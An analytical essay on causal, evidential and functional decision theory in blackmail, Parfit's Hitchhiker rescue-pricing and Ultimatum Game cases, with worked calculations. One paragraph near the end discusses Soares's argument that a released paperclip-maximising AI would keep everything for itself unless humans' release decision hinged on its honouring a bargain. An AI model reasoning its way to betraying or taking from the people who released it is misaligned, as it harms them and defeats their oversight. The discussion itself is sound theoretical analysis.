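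Defenders of EDT often argue that an agent who understands her own motives learns nothing new from her act, and so has no reason to choose it for what it would tell her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument doesn't help in XOR Blackmail. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay, because the predictor's rule links payment to a sound house whatever her motives.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version of the case, an AI system that trades on the stock market faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. A system that would refuse to pay loses $600,000 on average. One that would pay loses $100 million in 99.6 per cent of cases and $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. Before the letter arrives, even EDT favours a policy of refusing. Once it has arrived, EDT favours paying, because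 paying is then evidence that there is no scandal.

XOR Blackmail isn't extortion as defined here, because the predictor doesn't intend to harm anyone. An agent who is safe from XOR Blackmail may still be vulnerable to a real threat, as the recommendations of the three theories show.

| | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

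### Predictors who make mistakes

In Mechanical Blackmail, the FDT agent loses nothing by refusing to pay because the blackmailer is never wrong. Real threateners sometimes mistake a refuser for someone who would pay, and the refuser then suffers the harm. Suppose a predictor threatens everyone she expects to pay, and always carries out her threat if they don't. Let H be the harm to the target and *a* the probability that her prediction is right, which we assume is the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse.

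Someone who would pay receives a threat with probability *a*, so his average loss is *a*D. Someone who would refuse receives one only when she makes a mistake, so his average loss is (1 − *a*)H. Refusing is the better policy when (1 − *a*)H is less than *a*D, which means that

*a* > H/(H + D)

For Bob, H is $10,000 and D is $1,000, so refusing is the better policy only if Alice is right more than 90.9 per cent of the time. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, a policy of paying costs him $900 on average and a policy of refusing costs him $1,000. For the target of Mechanical Blackmail, H is $1,000,000, and the blackmailer has to be right more than about 99.9 per cent of the time for refusing to be better. Below these levels an FDT agent pays, so following FDT does not always mean refusing blackmail.

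Yudkowsky and Soares say this themselves. In their version, the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of those who wouldn't. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so their FDT agent refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. The paper gives the higher rate as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.

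Whether or not the two kinds of mistake are equally common, refusing is the better policy if people who would pay are more than H/D times as likely to receive a threat as people who would refuse. H/D is ten for Bob and 1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail. A threatener who rarely threatens anyone may still be worth paying if she is poor at telling the two groups apart.

Giving in may also cost more than the amount demanded, because it can encourage further threats. If paying Alice would lead someone else to extract another $1,000 from Bob, paying costs him $2,000 in total, and refusing is the better policy if Alice is right more than 83 per cent of the time. Further threats have less effect on the accuracy needed to justify refusing when the harm is very large. Even if paying led to nine more demands for $1,000, the target of Mechanical Blackmail should refuse only if the blackmailer is right more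 than 99 per cent of the time.

An FDT agent is in most danger from threats that the threatener would lose little by carrying out. If she loses nothing by making the threat, she gains on average only if the probability of payment is above E/(E + D), and an FDT target refuses if her forecasts are right with a probability above H/(H + D). In Mechanical Blackmail E and H are equal, so both thresholds are about 99.9 per cent. If the blackmailer starts out thinking her target equally likely to pay or refuse, she will start the program only if her forecasts are accurate enough to make her 99.9 per cent sure of payment, and an FDT agent refuses when they are that accurate.

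Alice's button, by contrast, costs her $500 and costs Bob $10,000. If she also starts from even odds and is right 80 per cent of the time, she makes $700 on average from each person she threatens. Bob would lose $800 on average by being someone who pays and $2,000 by being someone who refuses, so if he follows FDT, he pays.

Alice could ask for more. If her accuracy is 80 per cent, Bob does better with a policy of paying as long as she demands less than $2,500. That limit falls to about $101 at 99 per cent accuracy, and to zero if she is never wrong. With an FDT agent, she therefore gains by seeming to be a worse predictor than she is, as long as she can still pick out enough people who would pay.

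These calculations treat Alice's error rate as fixed, but how far she should trust a forecast depends on how many people would pay. Suppose again that she is right 90 per cent of the time. If fewer than one in 19 people in Bob's position would pay, then fewer than one third of those she expects to pay would do so. If she knows this, she will threaten nobody.

If the other people Alice might threaten pay, Bob can't bring this about by refusing, and at 90 per cent accuracy he does better to pay. But suppose nearly all of them follow FDT and are in Bob's position. Their decisions all depend on the same reasoning, so Bob should compare what happens if they all pay with what happens if they all refuse. If they would all refuse, and Alice knows it, she won't threaten any of them.

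## Rescue at a price: what the hitchhiker can be made to pay

A good predictor won't threaten someone she knows would never pay, but she also won't help him in return for a promise to pay later. The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He stops the only other driver nearby and offers her a great reward for rescuing him, which he can pay only once they reach his home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him than keeping it, so he knows that he will break his promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

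Parfit argues that the man can't save his life by deciding to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The man could make this decision only if he believed that he would sometimes act against his own interests, and Parfit assumes that he wouldn't believe this unless it was true. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person, disposed to keep promises even when doing so was worse for him.

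Parfit was discussing the self-interest theory, under which the rational act is the one that is best for oneself. He held that such cases don't make the theory fail in its own terms, because it implies that the man should become trustworthy if he can. But paying is still irrational under the theory when the time comes. FDT's proponents hold that paying is rational, even for a selfish person who is already safe.

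### A driver who reads faces

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky adapted the case to compare decision theories. The driver is now Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions and is extremely good at telling whether people are honest. Both he and the hitchhiker are entirely selfish. To avoid the trouble of small claims court, he asks whether the hitchhiker can honestly say he will hand over $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. He may also ask whether the hitchhiker has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing he will probably think another in town.

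A CDT agent in the desert knows that he will refuse to pay once he reaches town, because paying then can't affect whether he was rescued and would only cost him $1,000. An EDT agent would also refuse, because in town he already knows that he has survived, so paying would be evidence only that he is $1,000 poorer. Neither agent can honestly say that he will pay, so the driver leaves both to die.

As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, this assumes that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do in town. A less reflective CDT agent might sincerely promise to pay, get his ride and only then realize that he has no reason to keep the promise. The driver's extra questions make this less likely.

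Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that FDT agrees with CDT whenever the agent's own act is the only thing that depends on her decision procedure. FDT gives different advice here because the hitchhiker's expectation in the desert about whether he will pay also depends on his decision procedure. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki with the same title as Yudkowsky's, explains that he already has a model of his future decision procedure while he is talking to the driver. He uses it to predict what he will do in town, and the driver reads the result in his face.

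Once in town, an FDT agent therefore reasons that if his procedure returned "refuse", he would have known this in the desert, failed to convince the driver and died. If it returned "pay", he could have promised truthfully and survived, so he pays. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy and the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000. If she is equally accurate about honest promises, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

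Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full. They note that some philosophers nevertheless think we should pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest this may be because people picture the money in one case and death in the desert in the other, or because people don't want to betray someone who saved their life. If the moral explanation is right, the popularity of paying is weak evidence for FDT, since many people who would pay are thinking about gratitude and honesty.

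### Other ways to make the promise credible

A CDT agent in the desert would willingly commit to paying, because the driver studies his face after he has had a chance to commit, so the commitment can cause her to believe him. He turned down a similar commitment in Retro Blackmail because the researcher already had a copy of his original code.

The hitchhiker could give the driver his watch as collateral, to be returned when he pays. This works if the watch is worth more to him than the fare. Giving her his bank card and promising to reveal the PIN in town would not work, because he would have no more reason to reveal the PIN than to hand over cash. He could also sign an enforceable contract, but the driver would have to be willing to sue.

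A hitchhiker who valued honesty enough would not need such a device. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his readers would keep their promise because they are honest, and asks whether they would still survive if they were ideal selfish agents.

All these solutions limit what the driver can charge. If the watch is worth $300 to the hitchhiker, he will abandon it rather than pay $400 to get it back. A contract secures only as much as a court would enforce, and a CDT agent who values keeping his word at $200 will break it to save $201. An FDT agent, however, pays because being someone who pays gets him out of the desert, so he may be willing to pay almost as much as his life is worth to him.

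### How much the driver can charge

The price plays little part in the original problem. Parfit says only that the reward is great. Yudkowsky's driver asked for $100 in an early version and $1,000 in a later one, both tiny sums to a hitchhiker who values his life at $1,000,000. A driver who knew that the hitchhiker would keep his promise could ask for far more.

If she names a price and won't negotiate, they are close to playing an ultimatum game. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines this as a game in which one player proposes how to divide a "pie" and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about his own share will accept any amount above zero, so the proposer can keep nearly all of the pie.

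The hitchhiker's situation differs from this game because he is rescued first and can go back on the deal afterwards. A CDT agent would refuse to pay once rescued, so a selfish driver won't deal with him. An FDT agent can be trusted to pay, but this leaves him in the responder's weak position.

To find the most the hitchhiker should pay, let V be what the rescue is worth to him, P the price, and *a* the probability that the driver correctly predicts whether he would pay. We assume that *a* is the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse, and that the driver rescues only those she expects to pay.

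Expected value of paying = *a*(V − P)

Expected value of refusing = (1 − *a*)V

Paying is the better policy when *a*(V − P) is greater than (1 − *a*)V, which means that

P < V(2*a* − 1)/*a*

At a price of $1,000, with V at $1,000,000, paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces would be enough to create the problem. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, paying is better at any price up to about $889,000, and if she is right 99 per cent of the time, at any price up to about $990,000.

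Greater accuracy reduces what a threatener can extract, though it increases what a rescuer can charge. When a threatener can cause harm H, paying is the better policy only if she demands less than H(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table compares the two limits, to the nearest thousand dollars, when the rescue and the harm are each worth $1,000,000.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Most a rescuer can charge | Most a threatener can demand |
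|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 60% | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| 75% | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| 90% | $889,000 | $111,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The two ceilings in each row add up to $1,000,000. When the stakes are equal, greater accuracy lowers the most an FDT agent would pay a threatener and raises the most he would pay a rescuer by the same amount. Seeming to be a good predictor therefore lets a driver charge more, but it reduces what Alice can extort.

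At the ceiling price, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *a*)V, the same as a policy of refusing. This is $100,000 with 90 per cent accuracy and $10,000 with 99 per cent. The driver collects an average of V(2*a* − 1) from each stranded person who would pay, which is $800,000 at the lower accuracy and $980,000 at the higher. She can take everything the hitchhiker gains from being someone who pays. He still has no reason to regret being one, as long as the price doesn't depend on how much he is prepared to pay.

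The driver may not make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let *r* be the chance that she rescues someone who would pay, and *s* the chance that she rescues someone who would refuse. The ceiling is then

P < V(1 − *s*/*r*)

If the driver rescues everyone who would pay and mistakenly rescues 10 per cent of those who wouldn't, she can charge up to $900,000. If she rescues only half of those who would pay, but just 1 per cent of those who wouldn't, she can charge up to $980,000. The ceiling depends on how many times more likely a payer is to get a ride than a refuser. It makes no difference whether she rescues refusers by mistake or out of kindness.

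### The Decent Driver

An informal post on LessWrong describes a case in which the hitchhiker does far better by following CDT. A driver, Derek, finds Will stranded without water. Driving Will to town would cost Derek $5, but saving a life and the credit he expects for it are together worth $6 to him. He would therefore gain $1 by rescuing Will for free, so the post calls him a "Decent Driver".

Will values his life at $1,000,000 and keeping his word at $200. Derek knows this and knows which decision theory Will follows. He names one price and won't negotiate. He values his own word at $1,000,000, so if Will turned down the price, Derek would leave him to die. Will knows only his own preferences and that Derek would leave a liar behind. He doesn't know how Derek chose the price.

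Will values keeping his word at $200 and his life at $1,000,000. If he follows CDT, Derek charges him $199.99, and Will pays because once he is in town he weighs the price only against keeping his word. If he follows FDT, he weighs the price against both his word and his life, so Derek charges him $1,000,199.99.

The post wrongly gives the FDT price as more than $100 million and the CDT hitchhiker's gain as nearly $10 million. It also counts the $200 for honesty in the FDT hitchhiker's gain but not in the CDT hitchhiker's. The table gives corrected figures, relative to the outcome in which Derek drives past and Will dies in the desert.

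| | Will follows CDT | Will follows FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $199.99 | $1,000,199.99 |
| Derek's gain | $200.99 | $1,000,200.99 |
| Will's gain, counting honesty | $1,000,000.01 | $0.01 |
| Will's gain, leaving honesty out | $999,800.01 | −$199.99 |

On either method of counting, Will is exactly $1,000,000 better off following CDT. But the FDT price depends on treating honesty as a benefit Will gets from making and keeping a promise. If breaking a promise is simply a $200 loss, he could avoid it by not promising, and an FDT agent would pay at most $999,999.99. The CDT price doesn't change, because once Will has promised, breaking his word costs him $200 either way.

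The post suggests that CDT also leads to a better outcome overall. Measured in dollars it doesn't, because counting honesty, Derek and Will gain $1,000,201 between them in both cases. CDT only leaves more of this with Will. That may well be fairer, since a million dollars is a lot to charge for a service that costs $5 and that Derek would have been willing to provide for free. (Under the strategic baseline, his demand is therefore extortion.)

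### Where the CDT hitchhiker's advantage comes from

Will's low price under CDT depends on how little he values honesty. If he valued keeping his word at $500,000, Derek could charge him $499,999.99, and if he valued it at $1,000,000, he would do hardly any better than the FDT hitchhiker. If he didn't value it at all, he would never pay, but Derek would still drive him to town because Derek gains $1 by doing so. Will benefits here from being unable to make a promise that others can rely on, just as the secret ballot protects Schelling's voters from coercion.

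This inability saves the CDT hitchhiker money only because Derek wants to rescue him anyway. Suppose Derek dislikes the hitchhiker, so that saving his life is worth −$195 to Derek instead of $6. With the $5 cost of the journey, the rescue now leaves Derek $200 worse off before any payment. Derek can get at most $199.99 from a CDT hitchhiker, so he would lose a cent by rescuing him and leaves him to die. He can still get $1,000,199.99 from an FDT hitchhiker, so he rescues that one.

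The FDT hitchhiker lives, but by his own valuation he gains only one cent from the rescue. If every driver charged the most he would pay, being reliable would gain him almost nothing with hostile drivers and cost him a fortune with decent ones. He benefits from being reliable when something keeps the price down, such as competition between drivers or a customary fare.

The comparison therefore depends on both the price and the mix of drivers. Leaving aside the $200 for honesty, suppose that all drivers predict perfectly and charge the same price P to anyone who would pay. A proportion *g* of them are decent and would drive anyone else for free. A hitchhiker who would pay gains V − P, and one who wouldn't gains *g*V on average. Paying is the better policy when

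P < (1 − *g*)V

At a price of $1,000, paying is better unless almost all drivers are decent. If half of them are decent, paying is better at any price below $500,000. A driver who predicts with 99 per cent accuracy and never helps anyone she expects to refuse to pay could charge about $990,000, and at that price paying is worse if more than 1 per cent of drivers are decent.

Will also needs Derek to recognise, before naming a price, that Will follows CDT. Suppose Derek can tell whether a promise is honest, but can't tell in advance which theory a hitchhiker follows. If he asks everyone for $199.99, he gains $200.99 each time. If he asks everyone for $1,000,199.99, he gains $1,000,200.99 from each FDT hitchhiker and nothing from the rest, whom he has to leave behind to keep his word. He gains more from the higher price if more than about one hitchhiker in 5,000 follows FDT. In that case the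 CDT hitchhikers die, even though Derek would have gained by rescuing them for free.

Following CDT does not always protect an agent from exploitation either. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT loses money on average. They then extend it into a series of choices that forms a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

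The Decent Driver case also relies on Will's ignorance. He is right that Derek would leave him to die if he refused the price, but he doesn't know that Derek would have offered other terms to someone who would never accept that price. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does well when the agent's beliefs about the situation are accurate, so the case isn't a counterexample to their claim. It may still describe a common problem, because sellers often know more about their customers than customers know about the sellers' pricing.

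The post goes further and argues that someone who knew he would meet Derek would choose in advance to follow CDT. But Will has no such knowledge, and an FDT agent who had it could instead adopt a policy of refusing high prices.

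## Can the person in need dictate the price?

Derek could charge Will more than $1,000,000 because Will would pay any price that left him better off than dying. An FDT agent might choose a policy of refusing high prices. The driver can predict his cutoff, the highest price he will pay, and she would rather accept a low price than drive on with nothing. So it seems that he can dictate a low price, because she will foresee that he would refuse a higher one. If the journey costs her $5 and she doesn't care whether he lives, a cutoff of $5.01 should get him to town for $5.01.

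### Never paying

One reader of the post about Derek went further and argued that Will should pay nothing. If that were Will's policy, Derek would predict it and drive him to town anyway, since Derek gains $1 even from a free rescue. Will would then do better than the CDT hitchhiker, who pays $199.99.

The post's author replied that Will doesn't know Derek would help for free, so he thinks a policy of never paying would leave him to die in the desert. The reader agreed and added that Will thinks he is in Parfit's Hitchhiker when he is really playing an ultimatum game.

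Derek's price of $1,000,199.99 should make Will suspicious, though. It is one cent less than his life and his honesty together are worth to him, and a driver who knew nothing about him would be very unlikely to pick that figure by chance. Will could conclude that Derek set the price by predicting him, and would have set a different one if Will's policy had been different. But he still couldn't tell how low Derek would go.

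Derek would even pay Will 99 cents to get into the car, and a hitchhiker who could really dictate terms would insist on it. But few drivers are likely to be so accommodating, and those who would lose by a free rescue leave behind anyone who won't pay. If only one driver in ten would help for nothing, a policy of never paying is worth $100,000 on average.

### Choosing a cutoff

To get a ride from the other nine, the hitchhiker needs a cutoff at least as high as the driver's own, which is the lowest price she will accept. He usually won't know what that is. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from $5 to $100,000. Suppose also that he can commit himself perfectly to any cutoff, and that the driver sees exactly what it is. She charges him that amount, unless it is below her own cutoff, in which case she leaves him. For a cutoff of *k* dollars, up to $100,000:

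Expected gain = (*k* − 5)/99,995 × (1,000,000 − *k*)

The fraction is the chance that the driver will accept *k*, and the bracket after it is what the person in need gains from a rescue at that price. The table gives expected gains to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Hitchhiker's cutoff | Chance of rescue | Gain from a rescue | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $999,000 | $10,000 |
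| $10,000 | 10% | $990,000 | $99,000 |
| $50,000 | 50% | $950,000 | $475,000 |
| $100,000 | 100% | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| $150,000 | 100% | $850,000 | $850,000 |

Raising his cutoff from $50,000 by a dollar costs him 50 cents on average, because he pays the extra dollar only when he gets a ride. It also improves his chance of rescue by about one in 100,000, which is worth $9.50. He should keep raising it to $100,000, where every driver would take him, though even a driver who would have done it for $5 then charges him $100,000.

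Commitment still helps him, because without it a driver who charged the most he would pay could take the whole $1,000,000. But he has to offer enough to satisfy the most expensive driver he might meet, which is about twice what the average driver would accept. If drivers' cutoffs ranged up to $1,000,000, his best cutoff would be about $500,000. He would then die half the time, and his expected gain would be only about $250,000.

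People who need the ride less can hold out for a lower price. If drivers' cutoffs again range from $5 to $100,000, a rider's best cutoff is about half of what the ride is worth to him, up to $100,000. A rider who values it at $20,000 should refuse to pay more than $10,000 and accept that he will usually have to walk. Anyone who values it at more than about $200,000 should offer the full $100,000.

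### When the driver holds out too

So far the driver has taken any price that covers her costs. The beggars' argument depends on this, because in it the hitchhiker chooses a policy and the driver only responds to it. But she could also fix a cutoff in advance and refuse anything under $900,000 for a journey that costs her $5. The table shows what happens if she charges whatever the hitchhiker would pay, as long as it meets her cutoff.

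| | Driver accepts $10 or more | Driver accepts only $900,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker pays up to $10 | Rescue for $10 | No rescue |
| Hitchhiker pays up to $900,000 | Rescue for $900,000 | Rescue for $900,000 |

When the two cutoffs are incompatible, she drives on and he dies, although both would have gained from a rescue at any price between $5 and $1,000,000. Because each insisted on a price, she gives up the $5 profit she could have made at his price, and he gives up the $100,000 of his life's value that he would have had left after paying hers.

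An FDT driver has the same reason to refuse low prices that an FDT hitchhiker has to refuse high ones. If low cutoffs work because drivers give in to them, then by giving in she makes them worthwhile for hitchhikers to have.

### Why the driver may not believe him

The hitchhiker also has to convince the driver that he would refuse a high price. Suppose he can pay on the spot. If he follows CDT, he will accept any price below the value of his life, because refusing would only cause his death. He can announce that he won't pay more than $100, but the driver knows he will change his mind when she starts the engine.

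He would have needed to bind himself beforehand, for example with a contract that fines him for overpaying a rescuer. Few people sign such a contract before crossing a desert, and most can't bind themselves by an act of will. In the LessWrong discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough*, one contributor argues that people can't completely move a decision from the future into the present, even one about doing the dishes tomorrow.

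FDT is supposed to make such devices unnecessary, but the driver still has to detect the hitchhiker's resolve. In the original problem, she only had to judge whether he would pay $1,000 after the rescue. Now she has to judge whether he would rather die than pay $101, and every stranded traveller has an incentive to convince her that he would.

In *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers*, Athanasiou, London and Zollman examine when a readiness to refuse is profitable. They give the example of a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour. He has no work today and would accept $25, but a wealthy neighbour who knows he is idle makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $6. Athanasiou and his co-authors call people "Kantian" if they turn down offers so low that accepting would be degrading, and "Hobbesian" if they care only about the money.

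Kantians get better offers in a single encounter because proposers know they will reject insulting ones. A Hobbesian would like the same treatment, but she can't get it by adopting Kantian values for profit, because once a low offer arrives, accepting it is more profitable than rejecting it. She benefits only if there are enough genuine Kantians to make proposers wary of insulting anyone.

How many people must refuse a bad offer to make a better one more profitable depends on the stakes. Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide, and some people refuse less than $3 while the rest accept $1. If he can't tell them apart, he earns more by offering $3 once more than 22 per cent of people would refuse $1. Now suppose a driver whose cost is $5 can ask every stranded traveller for either $100 or $900,000. She earns more with the lower price only if about 99.99 per cent of them would die rather than pay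 the higher one.

A referee suggested to Athanasiou and colleagues that a Kantian who needed the money to survive could accept an insulting offer without degrading herself. They replied that their model can allow for this by counting only Kantians who aren't in such dire need, though they doubted that even a Kantian in dire need should accept. If the referee was right, very few of the people drivers meet in the desert will be likely to refuse an insulting offer.

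### The Ultimatum Game

The beggars' argument works perfectly against a driver who follows CDT or EDT. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a proposer who has $10 to divide with a responder. If the responder rejects his offer, neither player gets anything. CDT and EDT responders both accept $1, because the proposer has already made his offer by the time they decide.

Yudkowsky then considers a responder who follows what he calls logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT. Her policy is to reject any offer below $9. The proposer follows CDT and can work out exactly how she would answer every offer, so he offers her $9 and keeps $1, the most he can get. He treats her policy as a fixed fact about the world, just as the Countess took the Baron's policy as given in the blackmail model.

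A proposer who follows FDT need not give $9 to a responder who has committed to accepting nothing less. Yudkowsky imagines that both players can rewrite their own code. If the proposer gives in to any responder who has made this commitment, responders will rewrite themselves to make it, so he has reason not to adopt that policy. Neither player has an obvious way of committing "logically first", and Yudkowsky reported that nobody had derived a formal solution.

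Ordinary game theory doesn't settle the price either. The encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game* describes two sets of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. In one set, the proposer makes an unfair offer and the responder accepts. In the other, he makes a fair offer because she would reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. A CDT responder can't sustain the fair equilibrium in a game played only once, because she would accept whatever he offered. An FDT responder could, if the proposer can predict her.

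### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

In Yudkowsky's informal solution, the responder always accepts offers she considers fair or better, and rejects some of the lower ones at random. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepted every lower offer, a proposer who predicted this would never offer her $5. But if she rejected them all, two honest people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent could both end up with nothing.

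For example, if the proposer offers her $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly less than 5/6. He then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer her the fair share. She still gets her $4 more often than not. For an offer of *q* dollars below $5, Yudkowsky suggests

P(accept) = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever he offered. Because it is 1.01, his average falls slightly as he offers less. At $4, she accepts about 83 per cent of the time, so he averages $4.99 and she averages $3.33.

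The proposer can treat a greedy responder the same way. If she will accept nothing less than $9, he gives her $9 no more than 55 per cent of the time, so she averages less than $5. Yudkowsky makes an exception for terms that nobody designed. For example, a farmer shouldn't turn down a harvest because his field yielded less grain than he considers fair.

The idea grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, in which he proposed that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose a fair bargain is worth 12 points to each side, and each gets 8 if they fail to agree. The agent should refuse a bargain that gives her 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would encourage people to claim that 14 was their fair share. But she can accept one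 that gives her 10 and the other side 11. Rejecting offers at random has the same effect in the Ultimatum Game, where no such intermediate bargain is available.

Both versions waste something whenever the two sides disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that any bargaining method either wastes something or gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. In the comments on the earlier post, Armstrong proposed giving each side what the *other* considers its fair share. This wastes less, but another reader objected that each side could then be as mean as it liked without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a side that is mean loses a little.

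### How people respond to low offers

People do reject unfair offers, and Yudkowsky compared their behaviour with his rule. The acceptance rates he used match those in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In the paper's second study, 306 students each responded to 20 offers from a $10 pot, four each of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. The students understood that the offers came from earlier participants, and that the experimenters would pay some of the students, chosen at random, according to their decisions.

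Multiplying each acceptance rate by what the proposer would keep gives his average return.

| Offer | Accepted under Yudkowsky's rule | Proposer's return | Accepted by students | Proposer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

Against these students, a proposer who cared only about money would offer $5, though he would lose only six cents by offering $4. The students rejected offers below $4 much more often than the rule requires. De Neys and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, where people accepted 98 per cent of even splits but only 45 per cent of 7:3 splits and 11 per cent of 9:1 splits.

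Yudkowsky suggests that it may make sense to reject low offers more often when some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most people accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, while doves accept it 90 per cent of the time, which earns him $6.30. If more than one person in 14 is a dove, he earns more by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. The others then have to reject $3 more often to make it less profitable than $5 again.

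Calvillo and Burgeno also tested how reflective the students were, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Students who did better on the puzzles tended to accept more offers, which made them easier to exploit, though the correlation was weak. Yudkowsky read the highest scorers' acceptance rates off a graph in the paper as about 99 per cent for $5 and 92 per cent for $4. A proposer facing only those students would average $5.52 by making the unfair offer of $4, compared with $4.95 by offering $5.

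Calvillo and Burgeno take their results to suggest that people reject unfair offers on intuition and accept them after deliberation. Yudkowsky thinks the rejections look more like the behaviour of agents who know that others are reasoning about them. He cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in which people were much more likely to accept $2 if the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. That would be odd if people only disliked unequal outcomes, but it makes sense if they reject low offers to deter proposers from making them. The two explanations are compatible, because anger at a low offer protects people as well as a deliberate policy does if proposers expect that anger.

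None of this tells us much about the desert. A student who turns down $2 loses $2, and can enjoy having annoyed someone greedy.

### What the rule would cost a dying man

Yudkowsky's rule can be adapted to a rescue. If the hitchhiker thinks that a fair price is F, the driver's cost is *c*, and she asks for a higher price P, he should accept with a probability slightly less than

(F − *c*)/(P − *c*)

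He then has to decide what is fair. Yudkowsky's example of a fair division is the Shapley value, which splits the gains equally when neither party can gain anything without the other. A rescue that costs $5 and saves a life worth $1,000,000 creates a gain of $999,995, so an equal split puts the fair price at about $500,000. Many people would call that price extortionate and consider $1,000 generous.

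Suppose the driver and the hitchhiker sincerely disagree about what is fair: she believes in an equal split, and he believes in a $1,000 fare. She asks for $500,000, and under the rule he accepts with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. He almost certainly dies, although neither was trying to exploit the other. Yudkowsky's earlier post avoids such disagreements by assuming that a "magical" definition of fairness is already available. *Cooperative Oracles*, which puts the post's idea into mathematical form, lets each player have its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But two players who disagree as widely as the driver and the hitchhiker may still fail to reach a deal.

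The rule also works only if the driver predicts the hitchhiker's response and adjusts her price. Suppose he considers $1,000 fair and she asks for $2,000. He accepts just under half the time, and otherwise refuses and dies to deny her the extra $1,000. If she can predict this, she asks for $1,000 and he is in no danger. If she asks everyone for $2,000 regardless, the rule cuts his chance of survival by about half, a loss worth roughly $500,000, and doesn't change her behaviour.

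He would do better to accept $2,000 every time and reject offers at random only when the price is higher. This costs him an extra $1,000 if the driver predicts him, but saves his life if the driver doesn't. If he thought many drivers would ask for $10,000 whatever he did, he should accept that as well. He can still keep some limit on what a predictor can charge, but the more he has to lose, the higher he should set it.

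The driver must also lose something if he refuses. According to the earlier post, offering someone a worse deal has no effect if they can get the original one elsewhere. If the driver has one free seat and a second traveller a mile up the road will pay $900,000, she loses nothing when the first traveller refuses.

### FDT agents don't give gifts

A driver who followed FDT wouldn't necessarily charge less. FDT agents can cooperate where others fail to, but they do so only when it gets them more of what they want. Soares argues that people who expect them to be generous have misunderstood the theory. If someone fills Newcomb's opaque box regardless of what she predicts, an FDT agent takes both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Soares imagines one in which the other player is a rock with "cooperate"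 written on it. An FDT agent betrays the rock unless he expects most of the others he meets to punish him for it.

Soares discusses the hope that a powerful AI system that wants only to make paperclips would leave humanity part of the universe in return for being released. He argues that it would have a reason to do this only if people's decision to release it depended on whether it would keep the bargain. If they released it on a mere guess that it might, they would have released it either way, and it would get more paperclips by keeping everything. He adds that even people who could check whether it would keep a bargain could hope for a fair share only if they also knew what share it was offering and would act differently if that share was too small.

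Unlike the rock, the hitchhiker can hear the price and refuse it. But if he would pay anything to stay alive, he is in the same position as the rock, and a selfish FDT driver has no more reason than any other selfish driver to charge him less.

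## Threateners who ignore or target functional decision theory

The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail leaves an FDT agent alone because she forecasts that he would refuse. An unconditional threatener makes her threat regardless of her forecast, and carries it out if the target refuses. Refusing therefore doesn't prevent the threat, and the target suffers the full harm.

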